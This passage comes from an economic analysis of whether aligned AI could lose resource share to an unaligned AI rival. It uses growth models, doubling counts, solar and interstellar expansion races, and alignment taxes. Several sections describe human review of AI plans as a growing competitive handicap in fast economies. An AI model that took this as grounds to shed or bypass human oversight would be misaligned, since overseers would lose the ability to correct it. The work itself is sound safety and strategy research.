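Here σ is the volatility of one side's own returns. The loss, known as volatility drag, is 0.5 percentage points a year when σ is 10%, 2 points when it is 20% and 4.5 points when it is 30%. Suppose a careful side earns 4% a year on average with a volatility of 10%, and a reckless rival earns 5% with a volatility of 20%. The careful side compounds at about 3.5% and the rival at about 3%, so the careful side grows faster despite its lower average return.

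An unaligned AI that takes more risks could therefore lose resource share despite being more productive in an ordinary year. For example, if it grows 1 percentage point faster a year than aligned AI but has a 1% chance each year of losing everything, it has only about a 1% chance of surviving the 460 years it needs to rise from 1% of resources to half.

The protection is weaker against a group of reckless competitors whose risks are independent. If they pool their returns each year, the gains of some offset the losses of others, and the group grows at close to its full average rate of 5%. Without pooling, most of them may fall behind while a few grow very large, so a majority that outlasts most of these rivals could still lose to one of the few.

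Haldane showed in 1930 that when only the top performers survive, the more variable of two types can win even if it is worse on average. Suppose a careful type's scores average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1, while a reckless type's average zero with a standard deviation of 1.1. If a mild test eliminates only the lowest scorers, more of the careful type survive. The reckless type does better once the test is so hard that fewer than about 16% of either type pass. When only one in a thousand of the careful type can pass, the reckless type passes nearly twice as often.

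Whether recklessness helps or hurts a side thus depends on the contest. It hurts when growth comes from steady reinvestment over centuries, but it may help in a race where the first to reach some technology takes most of the resources. Recklessness also sets a side back relative to its rival only through damage that the side bears itself, so an accident that destroys a tenth of everyone's resources does not change the odds.

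### What owners can do that organisms cannot

Owners of resources can pool and insure their risks, which bacteria cannot do. If the owners of four independent ventures, each with a volatility of 20%, pool their funds and redivide them equally each year, the combined volatility is 10%. This cuts the drag on growth from 2 percentage points to half a point. A side that insures its members well could therefore recover more growth than it loses to a small efficiency penalty.

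Owners can also transfer resources, by consent or by force. Haldane's work on migration shows that a steady transfer can keep a weaker type from disappearing. In his model, selection favours the local type, but migrants of the weaker type arrive each generation in numbers equal to a fraction *l* of the population. If *l* is smaller than *k*, the local type's selective advantage, the weaker type settles at a share of *l*/*k*.

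The same equation describes a tax that transfers a fraction *m* of the unaligned side's resources to the aligned side each year. The aligned side's odds *R* then change at the rate −*sR* + *m*(1 + *R*), and its share settles at *m*/*s*. With a growth gap *s* of 1 percentage point, an annual transfer of 0.5% would hold the aligned share at half, and one of 0.9% would hold it at 90%. A transfer of 1% or more would push the share towards 100%. A single transfer of any size would only raise the starting odds, and the decline would then resume. The aligned side would also have to keep the power to collect the tax, and a stronger rival could use the same power to seize resources from it.

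People can also change their strategy on purpose, whereas each population in Lenski's experiment had to wait for useful mutations to arise by chance. Stanek and colleagues looked for mutations in the same stretch of DNA in the other eleven populations and found none, even after 20,000 generations. A company that sees a rival using a better method can study it, hire people who know it or buy the equipment.

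Finally, an organism's line grows only through its own reproduction, whereas an investor can earn a return from a business that someone else runs. If the aligned side owned part of the faster-growing businesses, its resources could grow faster than its own AI alone would allow.

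## How many doublings remain and when a gap becomes decisive

A growth gap in percentage points a year is useful for forecasting only while growth rates stay roughly the same, and they may not. AI that could do most human work would let an economy build its own workers, and growth might then become many times faster. If a thousand years' worth of ordinary growth happened in forty years, a forecast that the aligned majority will last 460 years would be of little use.

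A better unit of time is one doubling of the unaligned side's resources. We can then ask how many doublings it takes for a given gap to become decisive, and how many remain before growth reaches physical limits.

### Counting in doublings

Suppose the aligned side always grows at a fraction 1 − δ of the unaligned side's rate, where δ is the relative gap. The unaligned side's rate, *u*, can change over time in any way. After *N* doublings its resources have grown by a factor of 2^*N*, so its growth rate added up over the whole period (the integral of *u*) equals *N* ln 2. The aligned side's total is 1 − δ times as large, so its resources have grown by a factor of 2^((1 − δ)*N*). Dividing one by the other gives the odds:

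*R* = *R*₀ × 2^(−δ*N*)

For a given δ, the aligned side's loss depends on the number of doublings, not on how long they take. If δ is 10%, the aligned side's odds halve every ten doublings, whether those take 230 years or ten months. Lenski measures bacterial fitness the same way, by comparing how many times two strains double in the same flask.

The aligned side loses its majority when *R* reaches 1, which happens after

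*N* = log₂(*R*₀)/δ

doublings. For a side that starts with 99% of resources, log₂(99) is 6.63. It therefore reaches parity after about 22 doublings if δ is 30%, 66 if δ is 10% and 663 if δ is 1%. If δ changes along the way, for example because research shrinks the penalty, its average over the doublings takes its place in the formula.

Whether δ stays constant as growth speeds up depends on what causes the gap. If alignment uses up a fixed fraction of everything a side could reinvest, the gap in percentage points widens in proportion to the growth rate, and δ stays the same. If the gap stays at 1 percentage point, δ shrinks from 33% when the unaligned side grows at 3% a year to 1.4% when that side doubles every year.

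A fixed delay per doubling, by contrast, becomes a larger handicap as growth speeds up. Suppose the aligned side must stop for one week per doubling while people review what their AI plans to do. If its rival doubles every 23 years, δ is less than 0.1%. If the rival doubles every year, δ is about 2%, and if every month, about 19%. Human oversight that barely slows growth today could therefore become a serious disadvantage in a much faster economy.

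### How much energy is left to capture

Energy gives a rough physical limit on growth. People currently use about 20 terawatts. About 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach Earth, which is 8,700 times as much, or 13 doublings. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) puts the Sun's total output at 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, which is about 19 trillion times current human use, or 44 doublings.

Other estimates are close to this. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* that solar power on Earth could raise energy capture about 3,000-fold, and solar power in space another billionfold. Together these make about 41 doublings.

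The table shows the aligned side's share after the unaligned side has doubled 13 or 44 times.

| Relative gap (δ) | From 99%, after 13 doublings | From 99%, after 44 doublings | From 50%, after 44 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.9% | 98.6% | 42% |
| 5% | 98.4% | 95.6% | 18% |
| 10% | 97.6% | 82% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 94% | 18% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 87% | 1% | 0.01% |

With a 1% gap, a slower-growing side that starts with 99% of resources loses less than half a percentage point before growth has used up the Sun's whole output. With a 10% gap, it still holds a large majority. It becomes a minority only if the gap is above about 15%. If growth is limited to Earth, which has room for 13 doublings, the gap would have to exceed 50%.

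The starting share matters much more here than it does when growth can continue forever. If growth is unlimited, the slower-growing side eventually loses any head start, but a limit of 44 doublings can end growth before that happens. A side that starts with 90% of resources keeps its majority if δ is below about 7%, and one that starts with 99.9% keeps it if δ is below about 23%. A side that starts with half falls behind at any positive δ, and a δ of 10% leaves it with less than a twentieth of the total.

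These figures are slightly too favorable to the aligned side. If both sides draw on the same Sun, the limit applies to their combined use, and a rival that starts with 1% can double another six or seven times by using capacity the majority has not yet taken. Allowing for this, a 10% gap leaves the aligned side with 77% instead of 82%, and a 30% gap leaves it with about 0.3%. The largest gap at which it keeps its majority falls from 15% to about 13%.

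### Getting more from each joule

An economy can also grow by getting more value from the same energy, for example through more efficient computing. Landauer's principle sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase one bit. From this, Davidson and colleagues calculate that chips could eventually perform about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, compared with about 10¹³ today. That leaves between 21 and 22 doublings in efficiency, of which current chip technology could deliver seven or eight. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might allow more.

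If all economic value came from computing, the limit would rise from 44 doublings to about 66, almost exactly enough for a 10% gap to reduce a 99% majority to half. But the extra doublings reduce the aligned side's share only if it gets the better chips later than its rival. If both sides can buy the same chips at the same time, their output per joule rises together and their shares don't change.

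Measures of AI capability can grow much faster than resources, so they are a poor guide to how many doublings are left. Effective compute, for example, combines the number of chips, their efficiency and the quality of the software that runs on them. Davidson and colleagues think it could rise by about 33 orders of magnitude, or 110 doublings, if AI systems could use all the Sun's energy. With 110 doublings and a 10% gap, the formula would give a fall from a 99% share to under 5%.

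That calculation would be a mistake, because about 50 of the 110 doublings increase AI capability without adding resources. About 43 come from better software, which can run on the same chips with the same electricity. Another six or seven come from raising AI's share of the world's electricity from 0.1–0.3% to 10–30%, which diverts power from other uses without producing any more. If an AI needs half as much computing to design a factory, its owner still has no more land, metal or sunlight than before. Better software may, however, change δ by helping one side grow faster.

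### How long the doublings could take

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits a series of growth rates to estimates of world output since two million BC. In Hanson's preferred version, output doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting and every 909 years under farming. Under industry, the doubling time was falling towards 6.3 years but was still about 15. Hunting produced 8.9 doublings, farming 7.6 and industry at least 9.2. The economy had doubled about 26 times in two million years, and the Sun's energy would allow another 44 doublings.

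Hanson then considered a move to a new growth mode. If growth sped up by as much as it had in earlier transitions, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Even a new mode with a doubling time of two years would produce twenty doublings in forty years, and he thought the economy would then reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades at most.

Hanson tested the method by fitting the same model to data up to 1900. It gave almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but predicted that industry would become dominant around 2060 instead of 2020. It also predicted that output would grow 22-fold during the twentieth century, when it grew 37-fold. So the method did better on the speed of growth than on its timing. But the forecast of a doubling time of about two weeks rests on only three past accelerations, and one of those is the change from growth of animal brains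 to growth of the human population.

A more direct approach is to estimate how fast machines could build more machines. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, did this for a fully automated economy, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do all human work, including physical work through robots. He used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. With the production methods of 2017, such an economy could double its physical output about once a year if it reinvested everything. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, but to less than two years, and giving up fossil fuels would bring it close to two years. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive would hardly change the result, because they are a small part of total output.

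Binder's estimate leaves out new technology, which would probably make growth faster. It also describes an economy that has already replaced its workers. Reaching that point would take longer, and he expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again.

Consumption has a large effect in this model. An economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months instead of every 12. If the aligned side did this while its rival reinvested everything, δ would be 40%, and the aligned side would lose a 99% majority after about 17 doublings, or 17 years. People's spending on their own lives could therefore reduce their share far more than an efficiency penalty of a few percent, unless the unaligned side also spends heavily on something other than growth.

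Faster doubling may be possible later. Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the world estimates that physical capital would double in about a year soon after AGI, and perhaps in weeks once technology approached its limits. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* argues that factories can already double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, and that slow labour growth holds the economy back. Binder's figure is slower partly because it includes the mines, power plants and buildings that factories need. *The industrial explosion* describes three stages: AI first directs human workers, then runs fully autonomous robot factories, and finally uses tiny machines to build almost anything physics allows. On that account, the doubling time would probably shorten with each stage.

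The table converts doublings into calendar time. The last column gives the growth gap in percentage points a year when δ is 10%, assuming continuous compounding.

| Doubling time | 13 doublings | 44 doublings | 66 doublings | Growth gap at δ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 300 years | 1,000 years | 1,500 years | 0.3 points |
| 1 year | 13 years | 44 years | 66 years | 7 points |
| 1 month | 13 months | 3.7 years | 5.5 years | 83 points |

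With a 10% gap, the aligned side keeps the same 82% share after 44 doublings in every row, but the rows differ in how long people have to notice the loss and act on it. With a 30% gap, a 99% majority lasts about 500 years in the first row and less than two years in the last, where a legislature that needs three years to pass a law would be too slow.

Many forecasts are closer to the first row. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares published scenarios with a historical growth rate of 2.07% a year, at which 44 doublings would take about 1,500 years. In one scenario, AI brings only 1.25% total growth over ten years. In another, annual growth climbs to 18% by 2045 and stays there, so 44 doublings would take about two centuries. The paper also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects ordinary growth of about 5% a year until an AI suddenly kills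 everyone. In that case, the aligned side would lose everything without first losing much share.

### Claiming the solar system

About 31 of the 44 doublings depend on solar energy that never reaches Earth. Nobody owns that energy yet, and a side that claimed all of it could gain more than it would from decades of faster growth. Even an unaligned side that started with only 1% of the resources on Earth would hold more than 99.9% of the total if it took the rest of the Sun's output.

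It is uncertain whether one side could do this. Forethought's essay points out that other countries would see the danger and might try to stop the leader before it became strong enough to dominate them. The leader might persuade them not to by credibly promising to respect their territory. Simply arriving first might also give an advantage.

Very fast growth would make a short head start more valuable. Forethought imagines a company that briefly monopolizes the most advanced AI and acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, when the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month while the rest of the world's stayed constant, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Forethought considers this unlikely but possible. Binder makes a similar point about countries. If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead produces four times as much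 as its rival.

Energy in space could be captured quickly once the work began. Armstrong and Sandberg describe a plan to take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of mirrors around the Sun. It starts with one square kilometre of solar panels, whose power is used to lift material off the planet to make more collectors. They assume that each batch of material takes five years to process and put into orbit, that a third of the sunlight becomes usable energy, and that a tenth of that energy goes into lifting material. Under these assumptions, the whole planet is gone in 31 years, most of it in the last four. The collecting area doubles about 55 times, on average once every seven months. The timeline depends on full automation, but the exact numbers matter little because growth is exponential for most of the project.

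With a 10% growth gap, the proportional division that Forethought considers would fix the aligned side's share at 97.6% if it came after the first 13 doublings. The aligned side would still grow more slowly afterwards, but its rival could not take the unused part of its territory. If the unaligned side doubled every year and filled its own territory in 31 years, the aligned side would fill its own about three and a half years later, and its final share would not change. This works only if both sides respect the division, or if the weaker side can defend the territory it has not yet used.

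### When speed replaces compounding

Expansion beyond the Sun depends on travel, and nothing can travel faster than light. A group that spreads outwards at a steady speed *v* reaches a sphere of volume (4/3)π*v*³*t*³ after *t* years, so its territory grows with the cube of time, which is much slower than exponential growth. Each doubling takes 26% longer than the one before. After a thousand years of travel the next doubling takes 260 years, and after a million years it takes 260,000.

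A small difference in speed doesn't compound if the two sides expand in separate directions. A side that travels 1% more slowly than its rival always has about 3% less territory, because territory grows with the cube of distance and 0.99³ is about 0.97. But if both sides aim for the same stars and the first to arrive keeps them, the same 1% can be decisive. Suppose the slower side sends probes at 80% of the speed of light and its rival follows a year later at 80.8%. In a galaxy about 100,000 light-years across, the rival catches up after only 81 light-years and arrives first everywhere beyond that.

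Sandberg (2018) analysed this kind of contest in *Space races* and found that, over a billion light-years, a speed advantage of only a billionth of the speed of light makes up for a year's delay. A side that waits to improve its technology, or to decide what it wants, can therefore recover the lost time if its probes are even slightly faster. If both sides end up with the same top speed, the one that leaves first wins.

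In Sandberg's model, faster probes need more energy, so the richer group can send the same probes to the same places and get there sooner. A poorer group could travel faster by aiming for fewer targets, but a richer group that saw this could do the same. Better planning can also overcome a difference in wealth. In one example, the richer group starts with 80% of a solar system's resources and travels directly to a target 200 light-years away in 240 years. The poorer group would take 361 years by the direct route, but 214 if it first settles nearby stars and uses their energy to launch faster probes. The richer group could have followed the same plan, so it loses because it planned badly, not because its values put it at a disadvantage. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption would hold here only if the richer group recognised the better strategy in time.

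Dust grains and radiation become more dangerous at higher speeds, which limits how fast a probe can travel and survive. Sandberg found that neither group has an advantage once both reach that limit, so greater wealth stops helping.

Sending probes to other galaxies may take little energy. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that about six hours of the Sun's output could launch probes towards all 762 million galaxies within reach at 80% of the speed of light. A group with 1% of that output would need 25 days, which is trivial compared with a journey of billions of years. Losing most of the solar system would therefore not by itself prevent the aligned side from reaching other galaxies. This conclusion depends on making self-copying machines that weigh only 30 grams. With 500-tonne machines, the same launch would take the Sun's entire output for 11,400 years.

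Speed also determines how many galaxies a side can reach, because the expansion of the universe carries distant ones out of range. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes could reach 116 million galaxies at 50% of the speed of light and 4.13 billion at 99%. Even with no rivals, a side limited to the lower speed would lose about 97% of the galaxies reachable at the higher one.

Competition for speed might use up the resources that both sides hoped to gain. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled colonists who settle a star system, build up resources there and send out seeds to settle others. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty system, so the first to arrive gets it. If the colonists' values vary enough and the process lasts long enough, the frontier is eventually held by those who can sustain the highest average speed, while colonists who stop to use what they have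 found fall behind. Colonists at the frontier put their growth into launching more seeds, and so many seeds are lost on the way that, on average, only one from each system survives to settle another.

Sandberg doubted that expansion would waste much. Hanson's selection process needs many generations of short journeys, while probes sent straight to distant galaxies would go through only a few. Sandberg also calculated that the resources needed to reach very high speeds are small compared with the space a civilisation could settle. But he warned that groups would be unable to coordinate once they were far enough apart, so they would have to agree on rules before leaving.

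The worst rival for an aligned side would be an AI that valued expansion for its own sake and would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. How much the aligned side would lose to such a rival depends partly on whether settlers can defend what they hold. Attackers have to cross enormous distances, so a settler might need only a small part of its resources to keep them out. One rough guess is that there is an 80% chance that defenders have the advantage. If the aligned side kept nearly everything in that case and lost nearly everything otherwise, leaving the rival unchecked would reduce the expected value of the future by about 20%.

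The 80% is an intuition. The most efficient structures in space might be large, fragile and easy to hit. But Sandberg argues that settlers could destroy their resources rather than surrender them, so an invader who wanted them would gain nothing. That threat would not deter a rival that only wanted to stop others from using the resources. The 80% also leaves out galaxies that nobody has reached yet. A strong defence protects only what a side already holds, and a rival that was 1% faster could still reach most of the other galaxies first, unless dust limited both sides to the same top speed.

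## Whether an efficiency penalty lowers output once or slows growth for good

If aligned AI starts with 99% of resources, it keeps its majority over 44 doublings when the relative growth gap δ is 10%, but loses it when δ is 20%. However, alignment usually first appears as an efficiency penalty τ, and losing 10% of output does not necessarily slow growth by 10%. Depending on what drives the economy, growth may return to its old rate after some years or stay lower by much more than a tenth.

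Lucas (1988), in *On the Mechanics of Economic Development*, called these outcomes level effects and growth effects. A growth effect changes an economy's long-run growth rate, while a level effect only raises or lowers the path of output. Suppose a country removes an inefficiency that lowers its output by 5%. If the gain arrives over ten years, annual growth rises by about half a percentage point for that decade, then returns to its earlier rate. Lucas thought that most familiar inefficiencies work this way, which would explain why centrally planned economies had grown about as fast as market economies despite enormous waste. Many of those economies collapsed within a few years of his article, so they are poor evidence that waste leaves growth unharmed, but the distinction is still sound.

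### How diminishing returns limit the loss

Lucas drew on a model that the economist Robert Solow published in 1956. People use capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) and labour to produce output, and they invest a fixed fraction of that output in new capital. Technology makes workers more productive at a steady rate that the model does not try to explain. Output is

*Y* = *K*^α × *E*^(1 − α),

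where *K* is capital, *E* is the number of workers multiplied by their productivity, and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Because α is below 1, capital has diminishing returns. If α is 0.3, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only 23%.

An economy that grows at 5% a year and loses 7% of its capital to wear each year must invest 12% of its capital stock annually to sustain that growth. If alignment reduces its output by 10%, investment falls to 10.8% of capital, and capital grows at 3.8% instead of 5%. Effective labour, *E*, still grows at 5%, so capital becomes scarcer relative to labour and each machine adds more output. Growth therefore recovers, returning to 5% once investment again equals 12% of capital.

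By then output is more than 10% below its old path. The first 10% loss leads to about 10% less capital, which lowers output by a further α × 10%, which lowers capital again, and so on. In logarithms, the total loss is the original penalty multiplied by 1 + α + α² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − α). Long-run output therefore falls by the factor

(1 − τ)^(1/(1 − α)).

With a 10% penalty, this is 0.86 if α is 0.3 and 0.35 if α is 0.9. If an aligned side started with 99% of resources and its rival had no penalty, its share would fall to 98.8% in the first case and 97.2% in the second, and then stay there.

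### When machines can make machines

As α approaches 1, the sum 1/(1 − α) grows without limit. At α = 1, capital no longer has diminishing returns: twice as many machines produce twice as much, and no shortage of workers or land holds them back. Economists call this the AK model, because output equals a constant *A* multiplied by capital *K*. Capital then grows at a rate equal to

(fraction of output reinvested × output per unit of capital) − depreciation.

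Suppose the unaligned side reinvests everything, earns a gross return of 12% a year and loses 7% to depreciation, so it grows at 5%. A 10% penalty cuts the aligned side's gross return to 10.8% and its growth to 3.8%. Growth does not recover, because having fewer machines does not make each one more productive. The growth gap is 1.2 percentage points, which is 24% of the unaligned side's growth rate, so δ is more than twice the penalty. At that rate, an aligned side that starts with 99% of resources keeps its majority for about 380 years.

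The table shows the aligned side's capital as a percentage of what it would have been without the penalty. In every row, τ is 10%, depreciation is 7% and growth without the penalty is 5%.

| Capital's share (α) | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 92% | 86% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| 0.9 | 89% | 63% | 48% | 39% | 35% |
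| 0.95 | 89% | 59% | 40% | 23% | 12% |
| 1 | 89% | 55% | 30% | 9% | 0% |

After ten years, the last three rows agree to the nearest percent. A decade of data could therefore show that the aligned side was losing resource share, but not whether the loss would ever stop.

In the AK model, δ exceeds τ because the penalty reduces gross output while machines wear out as fast as before. If *d* is the depreciation rate and *u* is the unaligned side's growth rate,

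δ = τ(1 + *d*/*u*).

When growth is very fast, *d*/*u* is close to zero and δ approaches τ. With a 10% penalty and 7% depreciation, δ is 24% if the unaligned side grows at 5% a year, 13.5% if it grows at 20%, and 11% if it doubles every year. Faster depreciation raises δ. If capital lost 20% of its value each year and the unaligned side still grew at 5%, the same penalty would give a δ of 50%.

The same penalty thus does less damage per doubling in a fast economy, but more per year. If the unaligned side grows at 5% a year, a 10% penalty cuts the aligned side's share from 99% to about 6% over 44 doublings, or about 600 years. If the unaligned side doubles every year, the aligned side still has about 78% after the same number of doublings, which take only 44 years.

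### Which model fits an economy run by AI

Today's economy is closer to Solow's model. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of this research, Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain that machines cannot yet replace workers closely enough for capital to drive growth by itself. Rich countries have kept growing because technology has made their workers about 2% more productive each year. If AI made machines a close enough substitute for labour, capital could grow by producing more capital. In the simplest model of this, the growth rate depends on how many machines one machine can build in a year.

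*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that capital alone can sustain growth once machines replace people easily enough, even if they are imperfect substitutes, though the exact threshold depends on the economy. Trammell and Korinek show that capital still grows as in the AK model if only the industries that make machines can run without people. In that case, people lose consumption more slowly than they lose capital. If capital's share in making consumer goods is a third, a 1.2-point gap in capital growth becomes a 0.4-point gap in consumption growth.

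Trammell and Korinek also argue that such an economy is likely to arrive eventually, even without a sudden breakthrough. If people can build machines that do all work at some price, rising wages will one day make those machines worth buying. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes how physical capital might then become the scarce input and earn nearly all income. If AI systems respect human property, people and AI would accumulate capital side by side, which is how the aligned and unaligned sides would compete.

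In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) explains why growth would come to depend on computing power. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which an economy needs in order to keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed while the rest of the economy expands. Energy production is probably bottleneck work, and arts and crafts are probably supplementary. He assumes that AI can do any task given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit.

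Suppose people kept one bottleneck task to themselves. They could do only a fixed amount of it while AI did more and more of everything else. The task would become so valuable that it would pay to use computing power for it too. All bottleneck work therefore ends up automated, and anyone who doubles the computing power devoted to every task doubles output. In simplified form, output approaches

*Y* = *c*(*Q* + *H*) + *N*,

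where *Q* is computing power, *c* is output per unit of it, *H* is the computing power that human workers save by doing tasks AI could do, and *N* is the value of supplementary work that people keep. With a fixed population, *H* and *N* stop growing, so in the long run output grows as fast as *Q*.

Human labour does not protect the aligned side's share in this model. If computing power and labour are the only scarce inputs, total wages are higher than they were before AI could do all work. But total wages cannot exceed the cost of the computing power that would replace the workers, so they shrink towards zero as a fraction of output.

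An efficiency penalty lowers *c*. Restrepo treats the growth of computing power as given, so in his model a 10% penalty would make output about 10% lower without slowing its growth. The odds would fall from 99 to about 89 and stay there. The penalty would compound only if each side also bought its computing power with its own output, so that a lower *c* this year meant fewer chips next year. That is probable in a market economy, but less so if a government rations chips or an outside supplier gives each side the same number.

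### Land, energy and work that resists automation

Diminishing returns come back if an economy needs something it cannot produce more of. Trammell and Korinek use land to represent all natural resources, which now earn less than 5% of income. If that share stayed at 5% while machines replaced workers, capital's share would rise from 33% to 95%. An efficiency penalty would then go back to lowering output once rather than slowing growth for good.

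An efficiency penalty can cause a very large loss even if it doesn't slow growth permanently. If capital earns 95% of income (α = 0.95), a 10% penalty eventually leaves the aligned side with only 12% of the capital it would otherwise have had. An aligned side that started with 99% of all resources would end with 92%, and one that started with half would end with 11%. A 10% penalty would turn a 99% majority into a minority only if land and other fixed inputs earned less than about 2.3% of income.

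Land can still slow the aligned side's loss of share before the economy reaches physical limits. If the unaligned side doubles every year, the aligned side's 99% share falls to 78% after 44 doublings in the AK model, but only to 95% if land earns 5% of income. This assumes that each side keeps its land, but the aligned side might sell, because a side that gets more from each acre can afford to pay more for it.

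The 5% share might not last either. If machines are a poor replacement for natural resources, resources become more valuable as machines multiply, and growth eventually slows to the rate at which people learn to use resources more efficiently. Each side's output would then depend mainly on the resources it controlled. A 10% penalty would lower the aligned side's output by close to 10%, and having fewer machines would lower it only a little more.

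Work that AI cannot do has a similar effect. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) describe production as a chain of tasks. If one task is scarce, it limits output even when the supply of all the others is infinite. In their model, which they fitted to American data, automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, but explodes around 2060 if AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry.

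These dates are rough. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks businesses had automated each year, a step they call heroic. The dates also depend on when automation reaches the last few tasks. Jones (2026) likewise argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth cannot speed up until AI can do the vast majority of the tasks that hold output back.

While both sides still depend on human work, making AI somewhat less productive lowers output only slightly. American spending on information-processing equipment is under 2% of national output, according to Trammell and Korinek, so a 10% loss of productivity there would lower total output by less than 0.2%. An efficiency penalty measured on today's AI systems could have almost no effect on the aligned side's growth now and a large effect after full automation. The aligned side would be much worse off if its rival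 automated the last human tasks and it did not, because only the rival's growth would then follow the AK model instead of Solow's.

### Delays, running costs and bans

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the penalties of alignment into lower performance, the expense of developing an aligned system, and the time needed before it is ready to use. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly divides them into performance, cost and date. Each of these penalties can lower output once or slow growth for good, depending on whether it recurs and whether it reduces what the aligned side can reinvest.

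A one-time delay does not compound. If the aligned side starts growing a year late, it stays a year behind a rival with the same growth rate. AI Impacts gives an example of an alignment method with roughly this effect. Training advanced AI to have human values might take longer to get right than other approaches, but once it worked, it could need fairly few resources and perform very well.

A level effect can still be decisive if growth is fast. If the aligned side pauses for a year while the unaligned side grows by 5%, the ratio of aligned to unaligned resources falls by about 5%. If the unaligned side doubles every year, the pause halves that ratio, and an aligned share of 99% becomes 98%. If it doubles every month, it grows 4,096-fold during the pause, and the aligned share falls from 99% to about 2%.

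Repeated delays accumulate if each one postpones the start of the next generation of AI. Suppose each generation takes a year to develop and the aligned side adds three months of safety tests. If developers can start on the next generation while the tests are running, the aligned side stays three months behind. If they must wait for the results, the aligned side finishes four generations in the time its rival finishes five. If resources grow in step with the generations, δ would then be 20%.

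If the aligned side bears a yearly cost that grows with the economy, such as extra computing power to monitor its AI systems, the cost lowers the level of output in Solow's model and slows growth in the AK model. A safety team that costs the same however many machines it protects takes up a shrinking fraction of output, so its effect on growth fades.

The aligned side can also avoid slower growth by consuming less. Suppose both sides would produce 100 units and reinvest 50, but alignment reduces the aligned side's output to 90. It can still reinvest 50 if it cuts consumption from 50 to 40. Its growth then matches its rival's, so it keeps its share of resources but consumes a fifth less. This doesn't work if the rival reinvests all 100 units, because the aligned side has only 90 to reinvest.

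Finding an alignment method is a one-time expense if the method works for every later system, but the expense recurs if each generation of AI needs new alignment work. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* considers a case in which this work would normally take 1% of the cost of developing the next generation. If AI systems do the work and safety measures make it eleven times as expensive, it still takes only 11%. The expense could compound, however, if the penalty on each generation were much higher than on the one before. If the work started at 1% of development cost and that share doubled with every generation, it would exceed the entire development cost after seven doublings.

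A ban on certain investments slows growth in the AK model if those investments earn more than average and the opportunity persists. Suppose a tenth of an economy's capital earns 21% a year before depreciation and the rest earns 11%, for an average of 12%. If the aligned side rejects the better investments because of its values, its gross return falls to 11%. With 7% depreciation, it grows at 4% while its rival grows at 5%. If the ban covers only a single profitable project, the aligned side loses that profit and whatever it would have earned by reinvesting it, but its later growth rate does not change.

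The most damaging ban would be one that stopped the aligned side from automating essential work. Jones and Tonetti calculated that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while their existing machines kept improving, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023. The loss is so large because better machines are of limited use when people still have to do the same tasks by hand.

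In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) simulated one economy in which AI only assists people and another in which AI agents can replace both workers and researchers. The economy with agents grew faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year between 2025 and 2045 (median 2.6), mainly because growth in the assisted economy still depended on human population growth. In about 2% of the simulations, the assisted economy grew faster, because agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

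If the median gap of 2.6 points lasted, a slower-growing side that started with 99% of resources would keep its majority for about 180 years. The gap might well widen, because it exceeded 25 points by 2045 in simulations where agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce. Sytsma compared two separate economies, not rivals that trade with each other, and assumed that the agents were safe. Requiring a human to approve every important decision could similarly tie the aligned side's growth to the size of its human workforce. Having humans check only a small sample of decisions would avoid this, provided the number of checks did not have to grow with the economy.

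### Slower research

Alignment may also slow the discovery of new technology, for example if an aligned AI avoids dangerous experiments or if people insist on understanding each result before they build on it. Economists disagree about whether this would lower the growth rate for good. Their main models fit the equation

growth of technology = *c* × *M*^λ / *T*^β,

where *T* is the level of technology, *M* is research effort, *c* is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

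In Paul Romer's 1990 model, ideas do not become harder to find (β = 0) and growth is proportional to research effort (λ = 1). If alignment makes research 10% less effective, technology grows 10% more slowly for as long as the penalty lasts. Output per person also grows 10% more slowly if it depends only on technology.

In *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) objected that if growth were proportional to research effort, it should have risen with the number of researchers in industrial countries, but it has barely changed. American output per head grew by 1.75% a year from 1870 to 1929 and by 1.95% from 1950 to 1994, according to *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002).

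Jones therefore assumed that β is positive. Technology then grows in the long run at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, restates this as a general rule that steady growth requires research effort to keep growing. A constant penalty τ on research reduces the amount of useful effort but not its growth rate. The penalized side makes fewer discoveries at first, but this leaves it more easy ones to find, so its growth gradually recovers. Its technology ends up at (1 − τ)^(λ/β) times the level it would have reached without the penalty.

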